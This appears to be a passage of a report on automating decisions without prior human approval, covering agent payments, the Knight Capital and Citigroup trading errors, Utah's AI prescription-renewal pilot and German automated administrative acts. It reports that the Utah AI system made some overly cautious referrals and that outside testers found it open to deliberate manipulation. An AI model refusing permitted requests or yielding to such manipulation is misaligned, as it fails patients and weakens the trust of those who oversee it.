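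Suppose a customer signs a mandate for a hotel room in Vienna from 14 to 16 May, for up to €300. The agent books a room for €295, an hour from the centre, with no right to cancel. The booking meets every condition in the mandate. Google's protocol lets customers require that a purchase be refundable, but this customer did not think to do so.

| Dispute | What the signed record shows |
|---|---|
| The price was above the limit | Settles it |
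| The shop changed the basket after approval | Settles it, if the customer signed that basket |
| Somebody else used the customer's phone to sign | Shows which key signed, but not who held the phone |
| The agent misunderstood the request | Shows what the customer signed, but not what they meant |
| A fake product page misled the agent | Shows that the purchase met the conditions |
| The goods never arrived | Nothing about delivery |

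The mandate is strongest where a number or an exact match can settle the question. A human assistant who booked the wrong hotel could explain the choice, and might have phoned the customer before booking.

Existing refund rights cover little of the rest. The agreed text of the new regulation lets customers reclaim a payment that a merchant initiated if they had not approved an exact amount and the sum was more than they could reasonably have expected. In the hotel example, the customer had accepted anything up to €300, so €295 was no surprise. The right does not cover the customer's complaint, which is about the room rather than the amount.

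Wrong purchases would not end the low-risk exemption. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases of €100 each, and the customer did not want 200 of them. The unwanted purchases total €20,000 out of €1 million, or 2 per cent, which is more than 15 times the highest fraud limit. But each payment was authorised and nobody committed fraud, so the official fraud rate would be zero. A limit on the share of purchases that customers dispute would catch the problem, provided that disputing one was easy and somebody decided which complaints were justified. Without such a limit, the customer bears the loss unless the shop agrees to a refund.

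## Securities trading, order limits and stop functions

Nobody can confirm thousands of share orders a second the way a shopper confirms a purchase, so trading firms let software send them. Regulators require the firms to limit what the software may send, monitor trading as it happens and be able to stop it. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 had some of these controls and still lost large sums by mistake.

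### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker-dealer (a firm that trades shares for customers and for itself), accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the firm's failure back nine years.

Knight's order-routing program split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it sending orders once the original order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the original was complete.

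In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system emailed a group of staff 97 times with an error that read "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

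When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, 212 customer orders triggered the old function. Over 45 minutes the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a short position of about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

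Knight's technology staff made the problem worse when they intervened. They looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to repair it first.

Senior staff had seen a large position building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, and the monitoring screen neither displayed limits nor raised alerts. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a hard limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within a second. A $200 million limit would have stopped it in less than a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not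 for the router.

### What the Market Access Rule demands

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to broker-dealers with direct access to exchanges, which must have:

- controls that prevent orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole
- controls that prevent erroneous orders, judged by price, by size or by signs of duplication
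- controls that ensure compliance with the other regulatory requirements
- a written description of these controls and a review of their effectiveness at least once a year
- an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. This is an open legal norm that leaves the figures to each firm, whereas EU payment law sets the fraud thresholds. The difference is defensible because an order limit that suits a firm with a tenth of the market would be useless for a small broker. An inspector can still test whether a limit exists and whether it blocks orders, and Knight's router failed on both counts.

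The certificate gave little protection. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but he did not certify that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he had not noticed it. In the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had never considered whether the router might malfunction. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders.

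Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The settlement was less than 3 per cent of the firm's trading loss.

### The EU's limits and stop function

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Like the rules on customer confirmation, it contains "regulatory technical standards" that are binding law.

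The regulation requires human approval of the trading software rather than of each order. A person designated by senior management must authorise every new or substantially updated trading algorithm. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and record who made and approved each change. These rules might not have saved Knight, which made its mistake when copying the code. Comparing the cryptographic fingerprints of the files on all eight servers would have shown that they differed, without requiring human judgement.

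Once the software is running, the firm must check each order before it reaches the exchange, using:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum number of shares or other units for each order
- a maximum number of messages, so that software cannot flood an exchange with orders, changes and cancellations.

Another control counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it on again. This is a strong trigger for returning control to a person, because if the employee is slow, the firm misses some trades instead of making millions of unwanted ones.

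In addition to these checks, the trader in charge and a risk control function that does not report to the trader must both monitor trading live, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Knight was losing about $170,000 a second on average, so a five-second delay would have cost it about $850,000. Taking ten minutes to decide what to do would have cost another $100 million. The regulation requires a response "as soon as possible" but sets no time limit.

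Firms must also have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. It cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. If Knight had cancelled all its unexecuted orders after ten minutes, it would still have held more than a billion dollars in unwanted positions, and someone would have had to decide how to unwind them.

The firm must assess itself every year. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it, senior management approves it and the firm must remedy any deficiencies. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Article 9 does not require an outside auditor, but the exemption that lets banks skip a customer's confirmation does.

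### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK markets, reconstructed what happened over the next quarter of an hour in its *Final Notice* (2024).

The tool traders could use to work out such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

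The trader checked the value before continuing, but a price feed was down and the system had filled in a price of −1. Multiplying that price by 58 million units gave −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. Two hard limits, of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order, still blocked part of the basket. A final window showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

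| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup actually sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. The main reason it did not sell far more is that the algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day. At 9:07 the trader saw an unexpected position in a risk system, returned to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10. An index of continental European shares had dropped by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

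Live monitoring did not help. The desk that normally watched these orders was short of staff and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff were calling around the firm and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

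### Warnings compared with hard limits

Unlike a warning, a hard limit takes the decision away from the person who has just made the mistake. Of the 711 messages, 646 stopped nothing. The other 65 concerned hard limits, which stopped more than half the value of the basket although the trader had read almost none of these messages.

Reading all the warnings would have meant going through 40 screenfuls, which takes over half an hour at three seconds a line. The traders also had reason to ignore the warning window. After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a Citigroup trader had explained that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The trader in the later incident dismissed the warnings too readily, probably because most earlier ones had been harmless. Automation bias, in which reviewers accept a machine's output too readily, probably has a similar cause.

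The FCA criticised the design of the window and says that well-designed windows make traders pause and reflect. That may be true, but the trader confirmed the order even though the last window displayed a single total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Better design would probably reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

Citigroup had no hard limit in London on the value of the whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, which would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident. It also cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

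Even so, the new limit is 69 times the sale the trader intended. Had the trader typed one zero too many and tried to sell $580 million, the basket would have passed the limit and triggered only the warning that applied to baskets above $100 million. A lower hard limit would catch that mistake but would also block genuine large trades. The EU regulation therefore lets a firm release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The few orders that hit a limit thus still need prior approval from someone other than the trader.

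Size and price limits would not catch a trader who sells $58 million of the right shares when the client's deal required buying them. The order looks ordinary, and only someone who knows its purpose can see the error.

Limits also need people to maintain them, and the notices contain several failures of maintenance at Citigroup:

- In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff relaxed a control that suspended trading in a share after a 5 per cent price move. They raised the trigger to 15 per cent and did not review it until after the 2022 incident.
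- Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum size in a system for quoting prices about 985 times, 31 times upwards, without the approval that Citigroup's own procedure required. Its software enforced the limit, but the people it was supposed to restrain could move it.
- In May 2021, after engineers had switched off a check they considered redundant, a software bug disabled the control against duplicate orders too. The system sent over a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The monitoring staff received no alert, because the alert depended on the disabled control.

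Citigroup's auditors had also reported in 2020 that nobody in its European share-trading business monitored how traders overrode warnings. An annual review can find such faults, as this one did, but it does not ensure that anyone fixes them in time.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade and paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority. As in payments, the firm that removed the human step bears most of the cost of its errors. Citigroup still left a gap open in London for nine years that it had closed in New York, perhaps because errors of this size are so rare that no trading desk expects to make one.

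Some of the loss falls on other investors. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the volume. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### AI trading and the rules

Regulators have so far responded to AI in trading mainly with guidance. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, giving the wider use of AI as one reason for it (ESMA, 2026). ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the Act's duties on human oversight do not cover it.

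The briefing's guidance on ordinary controls reads like a response to the two accidents. A block that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not get round a hard block by splitting an order. Dismissing a warning should require an active step from the trader, such as re-entering the order's details. When an order is split, firms should also check the running total of the smaller orders against the original, which would have caught the fault in Knight's router.

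AI makes it harder to approve the software in advance, because a model may change after approval. The briefing warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each weekly adjustment made a model's orders 1 per cent larger, they would be about two thirds larger after a year, though no single adjustment would seem to need testing. Supervisors should examine how firms cover AI in the annual self-assessment. A fixed limit on order value would still apply whatever the model had learned, provided the model could not change the limit.

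The UK's FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls in August 2025. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the review introduced no new rules but signalled continued scrutiny. India's securities regulator said in May 2026 that it would soon issue guidelines for AI-driven trading, according to Kalinga TV's *SEBI to Regulate AI Trading Amid Rising Cyber Threats* (2026).

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in a 2026 speech covered by Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She thinks relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic. She is concerned that agents at different firms may react to the same trigger in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. Limits inside each firm do not address this. If 100 firms each sold $40 million of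 the same shares within a minute, they could all be well within their own limits while the market absorbed $4 billion.

The Bank is therefore considering whether the market needs guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would restrict or halt trading everywhere at once. A halt would also prevent investors with good reasons to sell from doing so, and it would work only if someone had decided in advance how large a fall should trigger it and who could restart trading.

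## Prescription renewals by an AI system in Utah

Limits on trading software catch orders that are too large or too far from the market price. A renewed prescription can be wrong even when the name, drug and dose match the old one, for example because the patient's kidney function has declined since the doctor chose the dose. Doctors are supposed to notice such changes when a patient runs out of refills and asks for more.

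In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced that the New York company Doctronic would renew some prescriptions with an AI system, and planned to phase out doctors' approval of each renewal. By October a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Utah therefore has a detailed plan for replacing prior approval, but no results yet from the AI system working alone.

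Normally only licensed professionals may authorise a renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. This arrangement is often called a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

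### How a renewal works

The patient opens an account on Doctronic's website and proves their identity through an outside firm that meets a US government technical standard for identity checks. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name and reads the drug and dose. It also searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over the case.

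A chatbot then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about any side effects, allergies, new symptoms, other medicines or recent illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Cases that are complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines go to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

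Software is well suited to checking identity and comparing doses, and the chatbot asks every question on its list, which a busy doctor might not do. The chatbot's weakness is that much of its medical information comes from the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a dispensing record may not show that a hospital recently stopped a drug, or that someone taking an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

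### Which drugs are in and out

The agreement listed 192 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excluded controlled substances, which the law restricts because of the risk of abuse. The May memorandum also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is less complete than its wording suggests. The list included metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, although the memorandum names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as useful information in a full health record. The list also included five drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

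After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to certain drugs, the office proposed stricter rules. For three of the drugs against clots:

- the chatbot must ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and certain painkillers, and any "yes" sends the case to a doctor
- the first renewal lasts only 30 days
- a doctor must see the patient at about day 90, check kidney function and confirm that they still need the drug
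- further doctors' reviews follow twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.

An outsider can test these return triggers. Some depend on the patient giving an honest and well-informed answer, but the day-90 visit does not, so it can catch slow kidney damage that the patient has not noticed. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It has since come off, as has butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills.

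The office chose to have Doctronic recommend, rather than require, that patients either share their health record or book a free video appointment. When patients decline, Doctronic is to record why. Requiring access to the record would have excluded patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22 per cent of Utah adults. But those patients are also the least likely to have anyone else watching for a problem.

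### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

The agreement moves from prior approval to later review in three stages.

| Stage | Renewals that a doctor reviews | When the review happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full prior approval | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Full later review | All, for the next 1,000 patients | After the pharmacy receives it |
| Audit sampling | 5 to 10 per cent each month | After the pharmacy receives it |

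The state has since tightened the condition for leaving the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advanced.

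The agreement names several benchmarks, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. For the pilots it later approved for diagnosing and treating simple conditions, the office requires at least 95 per cent agreement with doctors and no missed cases that the system's rules should have stopped. If a patient is severely injured, the automation pauses and full review by doctors resumes.

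### What 250 clean reviews can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the system gets a share p of renewals wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^250

If the true error rate is 1.2 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in the reviews is about 5 per cent. Higher error rates make that less likely, so reviewers who find no errors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1.2 per cent. The *rule of three* approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n reviews without an error.

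| Reviews without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this would allow in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An error rate just under 1.2 per cent may be tolerable if the errors are unnecessary renewals of a heartburn pill, but not if they are renewals of a blood thinner for people who have started to bleed. If the system made one such dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 per cent chance that the 250 reviews in the first stage included none. At that rate, about 100 patients would receive a dangerous renewal if the system then handled 100,000.

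Even the 1.2 per cent limit assumes that reviewers spot every error, but reviewers of machine output often miss some. If they caught only 30 per cent of errors, 250 cases with no errors found would be compatible with an error rate of up to 4 per cent. The limit also assumes that the 250 cases resemble later ones. The class of heart and blood pressure drugs includes about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug, and common drugs would account for most of them. Doctors might never see a renewal of a rarely used drug before the whole class advances.

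Patients still get their renewals during the first stage, so Doctronic could extend it without withholding the service from anyone. Reviewing 30,000 renewals at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one doctor's working time. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company charges 4 dollars per renewal, which is probably less than the cost of three minutes of a doctor's time. The company therefore has a financial reason to leave this stage early, which makes the requirement for state approval a useful check.

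### What a monthly sample can find

In the last stage, doctors would read 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals in a month, 10 of them dangerous. Each dangerous renewal has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of a 10 per cent sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 10 is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. With a 5 per cent sample, the chance is 60 per cent.

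A sample is more likely to include common faults than rare ones, so an audit could show that a software update had made the system noticeably worse. But the audit may come too late to help even the patients in the sample, since someone with a 30-day supply may have taken most of it by the time a doctor reviews the renewal.

Doctors could get more from the same effort by choosing cases according to risk. If 300 of the 10,000 renewals were for blood thinners, they could read all 300 and a random 700 of the rest. The agreement includes a quarterly analysis of cases that the system passed to a doctor, but that analysis cannot find dangerous cases that the system failed to recognise.

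Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to patients it learns of. A patient hospitalized with internal bleeding may not tell the website that renewed the pills, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. Comparing hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with those of similar patients elsewhere would give better evidence, but needs far more people. If a serious problem normally affected 1 patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to detect a doubling of that rate by the usual statistical standards.

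### The evidence so far

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, co-written by the company's two founders. The AI system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the doctor's in 99.2 per cent. The study provides little evidence about renewals, because urgent care usually deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last appointment.

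The first results from the programme, covering five months, came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, and the data come from Doctronic's own doctors. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. When the first reviewer wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor also looked at the case. The figures below convert the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

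| The system's recommendation | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. The higher figure is biased in the system's favour, because the second doctor saw only disputed cases and so could only raise the rate of agreement. A second review of the 655 accepted renewals might have lowered it. Doctronic would meet the 95 per cent pass mark that Utah set for its later pilots only on the higher figure.

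The 22 cases were not all dangerous mistakes, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may well renew the drug afterwards. The office's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. The office's earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that no one had notified the office of a serious safety incident in about three months, and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk by Doctronic's analysis. The office has since begun an independent review of the data.

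A more basic limitation is that the reviewers judged the renewals on the information the AI system had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention it, the reviewing doctor would probably agree with the renewal too. High agreement shows that the system and doctors draw similar conclusions from the same facts, but not that the system has collected the right facts.

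Outside testers also tried to make the system misbehave and, according to the office, found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to ordinary users and that firm blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Distinguishing deliberate manipulation from ordinary use is reasonable for a list without addictive drugs, since a person who tricks the system into renewing a cholesterol pill gains little.

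Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. This would spare patients some delay, but the 250 reviews would then partly describe an older version. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no rush to reduce it. The office has no robust evidence yet that the programme benefits patients, because it planned to measure most benefits in the later stages.

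### The doctors' objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

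The state refused to halt the programme the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This answered the call for an immediate halt better than the objection to the later stages. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) still described the programme's five-member oversight board as AI specialists, none of them doctors. The office and the licensing board have since set up a joint working group.

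The American College of Physicians wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently, and the statistics above support this. A pharmacist objected in Drug Topics (2026) that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients sometimes mention a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

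The office's best reply is that many renewals never involved such a visit. Doctors often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. A chatbot that asks about side effects every time may well be an improvement on a doctor who does little review. But the office also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the programme mainly covers. Nobody has good figures on how carefully doctors review renewals, so it is unclear how safe the AI system would have to be to match them.

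Running out of medicine also harms patients. The office cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals would help only some of those patients, since others stop because of cost or side effects, or forget.

### Who pays for a wrong renewal

Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice, and capped damages at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient with a serious bleed, these terms would have left almost the whole loss uncovered. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's FAQ now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either buy insurance for malpractice involving AI or self-insure.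 Becker's reported in January that Doctronic had bought malpractice cover. Self-insurance protects patients only as long as the company has enough money to pay.

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even where no doctor would read it first. The agreement protects that doctor from certain state disciplinary action if they only lend their name and have no contact with the patient. This is fairer than punishing someone for a decision they never saw, but the name offers patients less assurance than it seems to. Patients can still sue. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an AI error injures someone.

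### Where the programme stands

The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025. The office can extend it, though not automatically, and as of late November 2026 its FAQ did not mention an extension. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme.

Utah has meanwhile gone further with a different company, Nolla Health. Since 5 October, its app has assessed photographs of adults' faces and prescribed acne creams and gels, including to people who have never had them before. Doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10 per cent each month. If doctors found no errors in the first 100, the error rate could still be up to 3 per cent. But the most likely harm is red or peeling skin, so weaker evidence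 is easier to accept than it would be for blood thinners. Nolla also met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Other states have moved more slowly. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have sandbox programmes, but according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it is still unsettled who oversees clinical AI there. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and in January its founders were also talking with Texas and Missouri.

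The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, declined to comment at the launch and said the matter was outside its remit. Some experts believe Doctronic's system falls within that remit because it directly affects medical decisions. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

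## Benefits and tax decisions made without an official

German law generally does not let a public authority leave decisions that require judgement to a program. Under Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue an administrative act without any official only if a legal provision allows it and the decision leaves neither discretion nor room for judgement. Administrative acts are binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits and fee notices.

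Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt programme automated the recovery of benefit overpayments and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Section 35a would probably not have stopped it, because the main fault was in how the system established the facts, which the discretion test does not cover.

### Why discretion marks the limit

An official has discretion when the facts are clear but the law allows more than one outcome, typically because it provides that the authority "may" do something. An official has room for judgement when they must decide whether a vague condition applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post, and the courts accept a range of answers.

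Where the law leaves no discretion or room for judgment, it attaches one outcome to each set of facts. Any official or program given the same file must reach the same result, so an outsider can test the program against the law. If the law allows several outcomes, the programmer has to pick one in advance for everybody. The authority then never weighs the individual circumstances, although the law requires it to. Under German law, an authority that has discretion and does not use it acts unlawfully, even if an official could have reached the same result by using it.

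German households pay a flat fee for public broadcasting. The provision in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically if there is no discretion or room for judgement, and a fixed fee easily meets that condition. If the fee is €18 a month and a household has not paid for six months, it owes €108, and no official could reduce that to €90 out of sympathy. But the program can still have the wrong facts. If two flatmates each receive a notice for the same flat, one notice is wrong even though the arithmetic in both is correct.

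A hardship waiver fails the test because the law contains no formula for deciding it. Suppose a town "may" waive all or part of a building permit fee in cases of hardship, and a carpenter who has been ill for six months asks it to drop a €900 fee. One official could lawfully waive the whole fee, another could waive half, and a third could refuse because the carpenter has savings.

The town could write a formula, such as waiving the fee for anyone with an income below €1,200 a month. A program could then decide, but a carpenter with an income of €1,210 and large medical bills would not qualify, even though the waiver was meant for people in that position. Section 35a does not prevent the town from adopting such a formula, but it requires someone to change the rule openly before a program can replace the official.

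### The tax office's filter

Tax and social security have their own rules. The law professor Guckelberger explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024) that the German tax code and social code allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority decides whether to automate. Most German states have copied section 35a for their own authorities. All these laws rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions that national law authorises.

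A tax office could not say whether a return needs an official without some way of sorting returns. The tax code, available as Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976) with amendments up to February 2026, lets tax offices use software for this, called a risk management system. It sets four minimum conditions:

- the system selects a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to check in full
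- officials examine whatever the system flags
- officials can also choose cases for a full check themselves
- the tax authorities regularly review whether the system meets its objectives.

Random selection matters because it can catch errors that the filter misses. A filter that flags only unusually high travel costs passes every return with invented costs of an ordinary size, and officials who open only flagged returns never see these. The code does not define "sufficient", so a tax office could comply on paper with a sample too small to show much about what the filter misses.

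The tax return also has a field for anything the taxpayer thinks a person should look at, and filling it in counts as a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can therefore ask for a person before the decision is made, whereas a platform's users can complain only after it has removed their post. A taxpayer who misses the field can object to the assessment within a month, but generally has to pay in the meantime unless the tax office suspends collection. When the software makes a mistake in the taxpayer's favour, the state usually bears the loss, since few people object to an assessment that is too low.

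The government justified the reform partly by staffing. Its draft, *Entwurf Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren* (2015), warned that without the new rules the tax administration might eventually be unable to do its job as the constitution requires. So the realistic alternative to the filter was probably review by hurried officials, and nobody had measured their performance either.

The trade union ver.di noted in 2016 that the instructions and checking parameters would stay secret. The tax code forbids publishing details that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Secrecy is reasonable for a filter, since many people would claim €990 for travel if they knew that checks started at €1,000. But outsiders cannot find out whether the filter singles out a group, such as single parents, for no good reason. The tax formula is public, so taxpayers can at least check the amount.

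### How Robodebt worked

Australian benefits depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the income recipients declared with annual figures employers sent to the tax office. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer used to contact the recipient and examine the file, and could require the employer to supply information. According to the overview reposted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

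The new programme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old pace. Extracts from the official inquiry, in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describe what replaced them:

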